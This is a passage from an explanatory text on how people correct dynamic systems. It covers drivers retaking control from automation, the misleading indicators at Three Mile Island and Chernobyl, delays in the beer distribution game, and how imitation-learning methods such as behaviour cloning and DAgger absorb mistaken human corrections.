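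The assessor should then test at high urgency, with tight targets, unexpected disturbances and some people who are new to the system, because experienced testers may compensate for a fault without noticing. If an oscillation appears, its period gives a clue to the cause. In the crossover model, one full swing at the edge of stability lasts four times the total delay, so a two-second swing suggests a delay of about half a second. If the components' delays add up to much less, an actuator or an integrator is probably reaching a limit. The assessor should also have the person let go during the oscillation. If the system doesn't settle, its operators will need some other way to recover.

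## Checking the person at takeover: drivers who resume control from automation

A driver who resumes control from automation can steer in the right direction but too far, as a pilot does when their gain is too high. The driver's habits may have been right when they last steered, but the car's response changed while the automation was driving.

While automation drives, people lose track of traffic, so at takeover they may not know what is beside or behind them. They also lose their calibration, the match between how they steer and how the car currently responds. Drivers normally update this match without noticing, through constant small steering movements, as speed, load and road surface change.

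### Why an old match misleads

In a simple car model that ignores understeer, the sideways acceleration is v²·δ/L, where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians and L the distance between the axles. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the sideways acceleration for the same wheel angle. If L is 2.7 metres, turning the front wheels by one degree produces about 1.5 m/s² at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and about 5.8 m/s² at 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

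In a car with a steering ratio of 15:1, the driver turns the steering wheel 15° to turn the front wheels 1°. A driver used to turning the steering wheel 15° in town needs less than 4° on the motorway for the same sideways acceleration. Turning it 15° on the motorway would require 0.59 g of grip, but the wet bend in the Renault simulator had only 0.35 g.

Understeer reduces the change. With the constant K = 0.002 used earlier to explain stability control, the accelerations at 15 and 30 metres per second are about 1.0 and 2.1 m/s², so the response roughly doubles instead of quadrupling. A driver who speeds up manually from 15 to 30 can adjust along the way, but one who takes over at 30 has to adjust to the whole change at once.

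Watching the road during automation may not prepare drivers to steer. Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, had 20 people sit in a simulator that steered itself round a bend for 10 to 12 seconds before they took over. In some trials, the ground appeared to move 50% faster or slower than it should have at the car's speed. When people saw this false motion while steering, their paths differed by roughly 10 cm between the fast and slow versions. When they saw it only during automation, it had no reliable effect on their steering afterwards.

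The most likely explanation is that people don't adjust their steering to a speed they have only watched. They might instead have adjusted while watching and readjusted almost instantly after takeover, but in earlier experiments such steering errors took a few seconds to develop. The automated periods were very short, so the result is weak evidence about a driver who has watched the motorway for an hour.

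### The Stanford experiment

Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested this readjustment in a real car. Russell (2015), in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, gives the details. In the Stanford test car, X1, electronics connect the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the researchers could change the steering ratio between runs. Drivers drove along a straight lane at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) and changed lanes to the left or right when a light came on. The car then steered itself back to the start while the driver controlled only the speed.

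After four normal runs, ten drivers made ten runs with the steering ratio changed from 15:1 to 2:1, so that turning the steering wheel 2° did what had previously taken 15°. This made the car rotate faster for a given movement of the steering wheel, by about as much as speeding up from 14 to 108 km/h would in a car without understeer. The drivers then made six more runs with the normal ratio.

Drivers were told about each change beforehand, but in the first altered run they still reversed the steering wheel much more often than before, and the jerkiness of the car's rotation rose by about 400%. Harbott told Popular Science, in *New study*, that drivers tended to overshoot the first big manoeuvre and then had to correct. By the end of the tenth altered run, after about two and a half minutes of total practice, their steering no longer differed significantly from normal, though on average it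 was still slightly faster and jerkier.

When the normal ratio returned, drivers made the opposite mistake and turned the steering wheel too little for the lane change (Kubota, 2016, Stanford News). They also reached their largest steering angle later than they had at the beginning, an after-effect that disappeared by the last run. The equivalent on the road is a driver who hands control to the automation on the motorway and takes it back in town. Steering too little is usually the safer error because the driver can add more, but on a tight bend there may not be room.

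Another 12 drivers kept the normal steering ratio but had to push about twice as hard to turn the wheel, as if the power steering had failed. The speed and timing of their steering hardly changed, even in the first run, and jerkiness rose by only about 10%. Drivers therefore seem to learn how far to turn the wheel rather than how hard to push it. Designers should worry more about changes in how the car responds to a given wheel angle than about changes in how the wheel feels.

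Russell reversed the steering for 11 other drivers. Two left the course completely on their first reversed run and two more hit cones, while nobody in the other two groups missed the lane change. This supports the expectation that people learn a change in size more easily than a change in direction.

The times from this experiment don't transfer directly to other cars. The change was larger than most drivers would face at takeover, which probably lengthened the readjustment. But the drivers had 2.8 seconds for each lane change and felt much less sideways acceleration than they would have at motorway speed. At that speed, a driver may have no room for the first overshoot.

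### How gaze guides steering

Steering also depends on where drivers look. *Getting back into the loop* (Mole, Lappi and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that drivers usually look at the point the car will reach in one to two seconds and steer toward it. Steering in turn helps them decide where to look next. Automation breaks this link, and drivers look around more and at the road ahead less. In one experiment by Louw and colleagues, only 35% to 55% of drivers, depending on the condition, were looking at the centre of the road 200 milliseconds after takeover.

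But looking at the hazard in time isn't enough. Navarro and colleagues compared drivers who had just taken over the steering with drivers who had been steering all along. Both groups looked at an obstacle at about the same time, but those who had just taken over swerved round it more sharply. They may have looked too little at the road just ahead, lost some of their steering calibration, or both.

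This may be why knowing the traffic situation doesn't reliably lead to better control. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites work by Agrawal and Peeta in which drivers' awareness before takeover had no significant effect on collision risk or on the quality of the path they drove, while mental stress made both worse. Drivers still need to look at the road, because in the experiment by Louw and colleagues, those who looked at it least often were the most likely to crash.

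### Taking over quickly and taking over well

Researchers have mostly measured takeover time, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines as the interval between the car's request and the start of manual driving. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 review of 129 studies in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The spread reflects differences in urgency, what drivers were doing beforehand and whether they had practised.

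These times show when drivers took control, but not how well they then steered. Mole and colleagues describe cases in which distraction barely delayed drivers' hands or eyes but still affected their steering. Lane position can also miss poor steering, because a driver may stay in the lane only by making many corrections. Peak sideways acceleration can wrongly suggest poor steering, since the situation may require a sharp swerve. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* adds a useful measure of whether the driver's first steering movement of more than 2° goes toward the free lane or away from it.

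Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, studied 15 drivers who took over in a simulator at 60 to 100 km/h and had to steer round an obstacle. Drivers hardly steered in the first second, overshot between about two and six seconds, and steadied after that. The balance between opposing arm muscles took 5.8 to 7.2 seconds to settle in skilled drivers and 9.3 to 10.8 seconds in novices. But steering round an obstacle involves a large movement followed by smaller ones, so some of the rise and fall in steering would probably have appeared without automation.

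*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports the largest set of real takeovers, 16,446 from 364 drivers. The cars had driver-assistance systems that people must supervise throughout. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (how long until the cars would hit if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

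That can happen even with good driving, because braking takes time to work. With a closing speed c and a gap s, the time to collision rises only once the car is decelerating relative to the one ahead by more than c²/s. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 40 metres, that threshold is 2.5 m/s². If the driver takes a second to build up the braking, the gap shrinks to 30 metres, the time to collision falls from 4 to 3 seconds, and the threshold rises to 3.3 m/s². Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these conflicts were over within five seconds.

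Drivers often take over well when they have time. Pipkorn and colleagues had 17 people approach simulated roadworks on a test track at about 60 to 70 km/h, once after 4.5 minutes of apparent automation and once after 14. A driver hidden in the back seat was steering. The takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone. Everyone took over well before the roadworks, and nobody crashed. They started steering no later than in manual driving, although their speeds and accelerations were slightly higher. This doesn't conflict with the Stanford results, because these drivers took back the same car at much the same speed, so their old calibration still suited it.

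What drivers do after a takeover partly reflects how they usually drive. In *Once a driver, always a driver*, De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024) tested 38 Porsche employees in a simulator and found that their following distance and lane changes in manual driving predicted how they behaved after a takeover, even after allowing for driving experience. *Highly automated driving* reports that working memory was the main predictor of avoiding a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and experience.

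It is still unclear how often drivers oversteer after a takeover in ordinary traffic. The Stanford drivers oversteered after a large, deliberate change in the car's response, and Wang and Zhou's results concern braking. Overcorrection is therefore a well-demonstrated risk when the car's response has changed, but there is no good evidence that it usually follows a takeover.

### Comparing the remedies

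The most direct evidence supports giving drivers a longer warning. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which older drivers reacted more slowly than younger ones but took over just as successfully with 20 seconds' warning. Some cars give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before drifting out of their lane, much less than the average takeover time.

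A warning helps drivers look around and decide what to do, but the Stanford drivers knew about the new steering ratio and still oversteered. The car can use the warning time to slow down, which reduces the mismatch. In the simple model, a driver calibrated at 15 metres per second gets a steering response four times as strong at 30, but only 1.8 times as strong at 20. The driver can also make a few small steering movements before changing lanes.

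In a gradual transfer, the car and the driver steer together for a while. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) cites earlier evidence that shared control is safer and more stable than an abrupt takeover, and proposes a way to shift authority smoothly while allowing for each driver's preferences. If the software at first passes on only a quarter of the driver's steering, the old 15° movement at 30 metres per second produces 1.5 m/s² instead of 5.8. But the car's response keeps changing as the driver's share grows, so the driver has to keep adjusting. A driver who needs to swerve at once also gets only a quarter of the intended movement. Designers would need to test both problems before relying on this approach.

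Haptic guidance is a form of shared control in which the driver feels the car's suggested steering as a force on the wheel. The Stanford results suggest that such forces shouldn't upset drivers' calibration, but also that drivers who can steer normally against twice the usual resistance may push through the guidance. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares haptic guidance with a system that switches off when the driver pushes hard enough. Under haptic guidance, the paper counts a takeover whenever a conflict between driver and car begins. The takeover counts for the two systems therefore don't measure the same thing, so an assessor should also compare the cars' paths.

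A car that can stop by itself doesn't need the driver to respond. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study of people who may have been asleep, the car gave them 30 seconds to take over and then came to a standstill. Stopping is the best protection against a driver who doesn't respond, provided the car can still steer and find a safe place to stop. It doesn't help a driver who responds promptly but oversteers, so it doesn't replace a long warning and a lower speed. Driverless cars may also have remote assistance, which raises separate questions about who has authority.

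### Labelling the first seconds

Anyone who collects driving data to train a system should label the first seconds after a takeover separately from ordinary driving, because those seconds record the driver's readjustment as well as their judgment. For example, a driver who wants to move left at 30 metres per second might turn the steering wheel 15° left, then 9° right, then 4° left. A system that copies these movements will learn to swerve, although a single turn of about 4° might have been enough to start the lane change.

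The label should start at the driver's first action, and the data should also include the time the automation disengages. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median difference was only 0.08 seconds, but a recording that starts at disengagement can miss the beginning of the correction.

No single cut-off suits every takeover. Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum, given how long the novices in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues took to settle, but the Stanford drivers needed more than a minute of steering to adjust to a large change. The label should last until the driver's steering reversals return to their usual rate in similar manual driving. The data should also include the speed and road conditions when the driver last had control, so analysts can estimate how far the old calibration was off.

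*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) studies this period specifically, recording steering and pedal movements 60 times a second just after handover. Labelled data of this kind are worth keeping because, in an emergency, the whole manoeuvre may happen in the first few seconds. The decision to take over and the direction of the first movement can show what the driver thought was wrong, even if the size of the movement doesn't reliably show how far the car should have turned. A learning system should not mark braking as a mistake just because the time to collision kept falling immediately afterwards. In Wang and Zhou's takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

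## Checking the indicator and the time horizon: power plants and supply chains

A driver who brakes just after a takeover may see the time to collision keep falling for another second, even though braking is right. The misleading period can last minutes in a power station and weeks in a warehouse. People there often respond sensibly to what they see, but they are watching the wrong quantity or judging the result too soon.

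### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania heated water to about 300°C under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, controlled that pressure with a cushion of steam above the water. As Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains, operators learned to watch the water level in this tank and assumed that if it was high enough, the reactor had enough water. Their instructors also taught them not to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam they would struggle to control the pressure.

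At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

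Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes and began to replace the lost water. But the level in the pressurizer was rising, so the operators soon shut off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

The level reading was probably correct. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. Let W be the volume of liquid water in the whole circuit, V the volume of everything except the pressurizer, and S the volume of steam in that part. Ignoring changes in the water's density, the pressurizer contains

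P = W − (V − S)

so P rises whenever steam forms faster than water escapes. Suppose V is 100, W is 110 and there is no steam, which leaves 10 units of water in the pressurizer. If the circuit then loses 5 units of water while 12 units of steam form, the pressurizer holds 105 − 88 = 17 units. The tank is fuller, but the reactor has less water. Pumping in less water makes W fall further and leaves more of the circuit to steam.

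The operators could have recognised the leak because the pressure was falling while the water temperature stayed about the same. But they had more than a hundred alarms to deal with, and they took over four hours to realise that cutting the water supply had been a mistake. About half the core melted. The presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

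The commission also found that a relief valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators found the problem after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

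### Water levels in boilers

A boiler's water level can mislead operators in a similar way even when nothing is broken. Many boilers have a drum of boiling water full of steam bubbles. When a turbine draws more steam, the pressure in the drum drops, the bubbles expand and more water boils. The mixture swells, so the level rises even though the boiler is now losing water.

Suppose a boiler takes in water and supplies steam at 10 kg per second each, and then steam demand rises to 12 kg per second. The boiler loses 120 kg of water in the next minute. An operator who sees the level rise and cuts the water supply to 8 kg per second doubles the loss to 240 kg. Adding cold water also has a misleading effect, because it collapses some of the bubbles and lowers the level at first. Both initial level changes are inverse responses, and the section on flight gives the mathematics.

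Engineers commonly deal with this by measuring the flow of steam out of the boiler and the flow of water into it. The controller matches the two flows and uses the water level only for slow adjustments. This works because the difference between the flows immediately shows whether the boiler is gaining or losing water.

### The Chernobyl shutdown

Inserting control rods into a reactor normally slows the chain reaction, because the rods absorb neutrons, but at Chernobyl in 1986 it could speed the reaction up first. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the international nuclear agency's revised report on the disaster, explains that most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons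 than graphite does, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up.

The rods took 18 seconds to travel all the way into the 7-metre-high core. At a steady speed, the graphite would have needed about three seconds to push out the water below it. This mattered because the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods, and the upper and lower halves of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors. In that state, extra steam also increased the power, so a surge at the bottom could produce more steam and grow further. If enough rods had already been partway in, their first movement would have slowed the reaction.

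The operators did have a warning indicator, the operating reactivity margin, which expressed the absorbing power still in the core as an equivalent number of control rods. The minimum was 15. But the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result, and became unreliable during the test that led to the accident. The operators thought the minimum was for keeping the power evenly distributed, and didn't know that a low margin also made extra steam more dangerous. Even a margin above 15 would not have guaranteed a safe shutdown, because it didn't show where the rods were.

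Engineers had discovered the rod problem at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told other plants about it and promised changes but made none. Many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The IAEA does not know for certain what started the surge that destroyed the reactor. A drop in the flow of cooling water probably contributed, and inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor". The agency's first report, in 1986, relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely. The revised report puts more weight on the design, though it still criticises the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot when they could not reach the planned power.

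Automation would not necessarily have helped. The operators had disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, and the first report said this shutdown would have saved the reactor. The revised report says it might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods.

An operator can wait for a boiler's water level to settle, but waiting doesn't help if the first effect of a correction may destroy the system. Engineers then have to prevent the danger beforehand, by changing the design or by keeping the system out of the state that makes the correction dangerous. After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers made the shutdown faster, reduced the effect of steam on power and displayed the reactivity margin in the control room.

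### Ordering the same thing twice

In slower systems, people can do harm by forgetting corrections that have yet to take effect. Suppose a warehouse is 100 units short, delivery takes four weeks, and regular orders cover normal sales. The manager looks at the shelves every week and orders whatever is missing. The gap stays at 100 for four weeks, so the manager orders 100 units four times. The first delivery closes the gap, and the next three leave the warehouse with 300 units too many.

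In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) studied this mistake with the beer distribution game, a board game developed at MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place a new order, which takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case they owe a customer costs $1. The players may not discuss their decisions. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week five onward, but only the retailer sees this.

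The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. Orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week at the retailer and 32 at the factory, although customers never bought more than eight. Stocks ran out, then piled up well beyond their starting level. Sterman analysed 11 of the 48 games, which involved 44 players, and discarded the rest because of accounting errors. The discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so the average may understate the problem.

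The benchmark came from a computer that followed a simple ordering rule using only the information the players had. However, Sterman found the best settings for the rule by trying many of them against the same customer demand. The players could not test their decisions against that demand beforehand, so part of the tenfold difference is due to hindsight.

A more useful result is how people decided what to order. Sterman found that a simple formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in their orders:

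order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·units on order)

Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the units already on order that the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds. The table applies this to the warehouse, leaving out the regular orders.

| Weekly order | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Later | Total |
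|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole visible gap | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Gap minus 34% of units on order | 100 | 66 | 43.6 | 28.7 | 0 | 238.3 |
| A quarter of the visible gap | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| Gap minus all units on order | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Ordering only a quarter of the gap greatly reduces the surplus, but it fills the shelves three weeks later than ordering the whole gap once. A manager who tracks pending orders can correct quickly without overshooting.

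In the experiment, the factory manager of a team called Grizzly ignored everything on order and tried to close about two-thirds of the gap each week. Production orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. The factory manager of another team, Suds, counted everything on order. The Suds distributor's orders also rose to 50 cases a week, but the manager raised production by slightly less, which damped the swing.

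Playing the game did not teach people what had gone wrong. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw customer demand, most drew a large wave, and some refused to believe that it had been almost constant. Many thought better forecasts would have helped, but a manager with a perfect forecast will still order too much if they ignore the orders already on the way.

Sterman doubts that managers of real companies forget their own orders. The greater danger is in markets where each company sees a shortage but not how much its competitors are already building. Between 1947 and 1987, US production of materials fluctuated more around its trend than production of consumer goods, as one would expect from the game. But this doesn't prove that the cause was the same.

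### Delays that people can't see

People cope better with a delay if they can watch it. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder summarise earlier experiments in which people directed firefighting units in a simulated forest. The participants learned to allow for the units' travel time, which they could see on the map, by sending many units quickly. They had much more trouble with dead time, in which a command has no effect, and with late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that people have to infer these delays.

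Even when people could see the delays, they did not match the number of units precisely to each fire. In one experiment, ten students sent an average of 3.2 units to fires that needed one, and 4.2 to fires that needed four. This put out the small fires but tied up units that another fire might have needed. The students also moved most of their units into new positions before a fire began. When the researchers prevented this in a second experiment with 40 people, the participants no longer distinguished between fires that needed different numbers of units. People seem to have been shortening the delay, which is often a sensible strategy, instead of learning to allow for it.

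The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner found similar difficulties. He and a colleague had people control the temperature of a simulated refrigerated warehouse by hand, and many failed because the temperature responded late. When airline pilots later tried a version of this task, just under 30% adapted to the delay and reached the target. Dörner also asked people to act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with about 2,000 variables, and they generally did badly. That result is harder to interpret because, with so many variables, people can fail for reasons other than delay.

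### Forrester's argument about social systems

Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, thought that governments make the same mistakes. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued that obvious policies often treat symptoms, bring improvement for five to ten years and then make matters worse. He wrote that even when people find a policy with a powerful effect, they will probably push it in the wrong direction.

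His main example was low-cost housing. In his computer model of a city, which grew out of work with a former mayor of Boston, poor districts have too many cheap homes and too few jobs. Building more cheap homes attracts more people who need work and takes up land that employers could use. The district becomes poorer, which increases the pressure to build even more.

The argument depends on how many people move. Suppose a district has 10,000 workers and 9,000 jobs, so 10% are unemployed. If new homes attract another 1,000 workers but no jobs, unemployment rises to about 18%. If the homes only relieve overcrowding among people who already live there, unemployment stays at 10% and they live better. Even if unemployment rises, the newcomers may be better off than before, in which case the district's unemployment rate is the wrong measure of whether the policy helps poor people.

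Forrester based such relationships on what people believed about each part of a system, rather than deriving them statistically from historical data. He then used a computer to calculate how the parts would interact. This can expose contradictions in people's beliefs, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are true. An editor's note to the magazine reprint *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)* warned readers that Forrester's statements about population and pollution described the model and not necessarily the real world.

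In one run of Forrester's world model, declining quality of life stopped population growth by 2020. The world's population passed eight billion in 2022 and is still growing. Forrester presented that run as one of several possible futures, so the wrong prediction counts against that scenario more than against his general argument.

The laboratory results don't depend on Forrester's models. In the beer game, Sterman knew what customers had ordered and could trace the swings to the players' decisions. He also pointed out that earlier ordering rules, including one of Forrester's from 1961, had not been tested experimentally, which his own experiments did. The experiments show that people misjudge delays, but they don't show that cheap housing harms cities. Forrester's argument is a good reason to follow a policy's effects for more than five years, but it doesn't justify assuming that the obvious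 policy is wrong.

### What helps people correct slow systems

Showing people what is already on the way helps less than one might expect. In the beer game, players could see the cases in transit, which were represented by pennies on the board. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, people managed investment in a simulated economy with perfect information and still failed to allow for investments they had already started. Croson and Donohue later gave beer game players more information about customer demand, and their results improved but were still poor.

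A display could subtract the units on order from the gap for the user. In week two of the warehouse example, it would show a remaining gap of zero instead of separately showing a gap of 100 and 100 units on order. These experiments did not test such a display, but it would address the mistake that Sterman measured.

Practice can also help. In two experiments, Fu and Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University found that people became significantly better at the beer game with repeated play. This is evidence that people can learn to manage such systems. Sterman's results came from a single game, so they didn't show whether people improve over repeated games. Simulators are especially useful for slow systems because people can experience 36 weeks of consequences in 90 minutes.

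Simulator training helps only if it includes the misleading situation. The Kemeny commission found that the simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure. More training on it would have strengthened the habit that caused the trouble.

Decision rules had the largest measured effect. When Sterman replaced the players with formulas fitted to their decisions, costs fell by about 5%, because the formulas didn't vary erratically from week to week. The benchmark rule, which counted every unit on order, cut costs by 90%, though with the advantage of hindsight. Applying a rule consistently therefore helps little if the rule leaves out something important.

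US regulators introduced a better rule for reactors after Three Mile Island. Operators generally had to keep the emergency pumps running until the water was at least 28°C below its boiling point at the current pressure. A high level in the pressurizer was no longer enough reason to cut the water supply.

### How to check an indicator

An assessor should first find out which quantity the person correcting the system sees, and what else can change it. At Three Mile Island, the light showed a command to the valve, not the valve's position, and the pressurizer level depended on steam as well as water. People who rate an AI's answers but see only part of its work may have a similar problem.

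The assessor should then look for ways the reading could improve while safety gets worse, and reproduce them in a simulator. They could simulate a leak, a jammed valve or a late delivery, and see whether people's usual correction makes the hidden problem worse. If it does, the display needs another measurement that reveals the problem, such as the flows into and out of a boiler.

The assessor also needs to know how long a correction takes to have its full effect. The small test pushes used to find the direction of effect will also provide this, if the assessor records how long the response takes to settle. If the response takes four weeks and people make a decision every week, they will make four decisions before they see the full result of the first. They then need a running total of pending corrections, or a rule that makes them wait.

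Records used to train a learning system should also include that total. Otherwise, when a good manager sees a shortage of 100 units and orders nothing because 100 are already on the way, the system may learn to ignore shortages.

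## What a learning system absorbs from a mistaken correction

A system can learn the wrong lesson from a complete and accurate record of corrections if the person who made them misunderstood the controls. With some methods, each correction increases the system's confidence in that lesson.

### How copying works

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Engineers record what a person does in many situations and train a policy to predict the person's action from the sensor readings. The policy makes few mistakes in situations like the recorded ones. But a single mistake can take it into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it has no examples to copy and will probably make more mistakes.

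*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how the harm from a learned policy's mistakes can grow with the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy differs from the person with probability ε in the situations that the person visits. The policy's total loss can then exceed the person's by up to T²ε. With ε = 0.001, that is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200 steps, because doubling the length doubles both the chances to make a mistake and the number of steps each mistake can affect.

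The proposed remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy runs, and the person says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Engineers add these answers to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. If the policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches, its total penalty over T steps exceeds the person's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the person takes over afterward. If the person can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 2 and ε = 0.001, the limit on the extra penalty is 0.2 for 100 steps and 0.4 for 200.

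Behaviour cloning doesn't always fall short of the person's performance by as much as T²ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this shortfall can grow in proportion to T instead, if engineers train a single policy for all steps with a suitable measure of error and the person always acts the same way in the same situation.

DAgger is awkward for people, who have to say how they would steer while something else is steering. Sharing control step by step is no easier, because the car then seems to respond late. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (*HG-DAgger*, 2018) compare the effect of this delay to a pilot-induced oscillation. In their human-gated version, the person takes over when the situation looks unsafe and keeps full control until it looks safe again. The system records the person's actions only while they are in control.

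Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars to steer around. Each method started from 10,000 recorded actions, then had five rounds of further training, most of which added 2,000 more. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned to stay on the road and avoid collisions faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, perhaps because people gave worse answers as they lost control of the car. But Kelly and colleagues warn that human gating doesn't suit tasks in which people can't recognise danger and react quickly, which include many of the emergencies described so far.

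### Copying a mistake where it costs most

All these guarantees compare the policy with the person, not with the best possible action. Foster and colleagues state that their expert need not be optimal. If a person's actions incur a penalty of 50, a perfect copy incurs the same penalty. If the person pushes the wrong way, the guarantees ensure only that the policy will perform nearly as badly as the person does.

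Human gating also concentrates the data in dangerous situations, because those are the ones where people step in. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 actions from ordinary driving and 200 from front-wheel skids, and the driver steered further into the bend in all 200. A policy that copies the driver perfectly is right 98% of the time but wrong in every skid. Engineers who test it against more recordings of the same driver will see perfect agreement, because the driver and the policy make the same mistake.

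Giving some records more weight can make this worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Sirius, a method that weights each recorded action based on the history of interventions. If such a method counted each intervention ten times, the 200 bad examples would have the influence of 2,000.

Methods that clean up human data mostly deal with mistakes that vary from one action to the next. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) warns that flexible policies tend to fit noisy corrections too closely. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) looks for a simple policy that explains the trend in people's actions, which makes sense when a person tries to hit a puck and sometimes misses. It would probably not help with a driver who always steers the wrong way in a skid, because the trend itself is wrong.

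### What happens with real corrections

Sound corrections can also mislead a policy. In a robot study, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 steps of human intervention with what the fully trained policy would have done in the same situations. They estimated that the policy's actions were at least as good. Both the people and the policy succeeded in roughly 70–80% of attempts, so the researchers think the two had often found different ways to do the task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A policy that has to copy the person while it is learning another way is pulled between the two.

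The same study casts doubt on how researchers test these methods. When simulated people stepped in after progress stalled, as the real participants did, the tests ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people. The ranking was less accurate when the simulated people reacted to a single bad action, which is how many researchers assume people behave. Six methods is a small sample, but the result suggests that a method that looks robust in tests with unrealistic simulated people may not be robust in use.

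*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that late takeovers can significantly degrade the learned policy, even when the person taking over is an expert. As a policy improves, experts may trust it to recover from small mistakes, and so step in later when it doesn't. The policy then learns from examples of getting out of serious trouble, but not of avoiding the first mistake.

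Interventions are still valuable when people know what they are doing. Across the seven robot tasks in *AutoIntervene* (2026), two rounds of interventions improved policies more overall than additional complete demonstrations did. Results were best when software decided when to return control to the policy. People sometimes kept control after the robot had recovered, which diluted the useful part of the recording.

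### What to ask a manufacturer

Car makers have supported this research. A subsidiary of the Chinese manufacturer SAIC helped fund the human-gated DAgger study and supplied its test car. One of Teegavarapu's co-authors works at the Toyota Research Institute. These are research projects, so they don't show whether either company trains its products on customers' takeovers.

An assessor should ask the manufacturer whether its software copies a driver's takeovers, infers goals from them or counts them against the automation. The assessor should also ask who checks whether the driver's action helped, and whether the record includes the operating regime.

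### Working out what a person wants

In reward inference, a machine infers the goal behind a person's action and represents it as a reward, which is a score for each outcome. If it infers the reward correctly, it can look for a better way to achieve the goal than the person found.

To get from actions to rewards, the system needs a model of how people choose. The usual one says that people choose better actions more often:

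probability of an action ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

Here β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high β they almost always choose the best one.

Suppose a person wants a machine to go right. Going the way they want is worth +1 to them and the other way is worth −1. They press a control that they believe will move the machine right, but it moves the machine left. The learner models the control correctly, models the person as knowing what it does, and starts with equal probability on both goals. With β = 1, someone who wanted left would press this control with probability e/(e + e⁻¹) = 0.88, and someone who wanted right would press it with probability 0.12. After one press, the learner therefore assigns probability 0.88 to the person wanting left.

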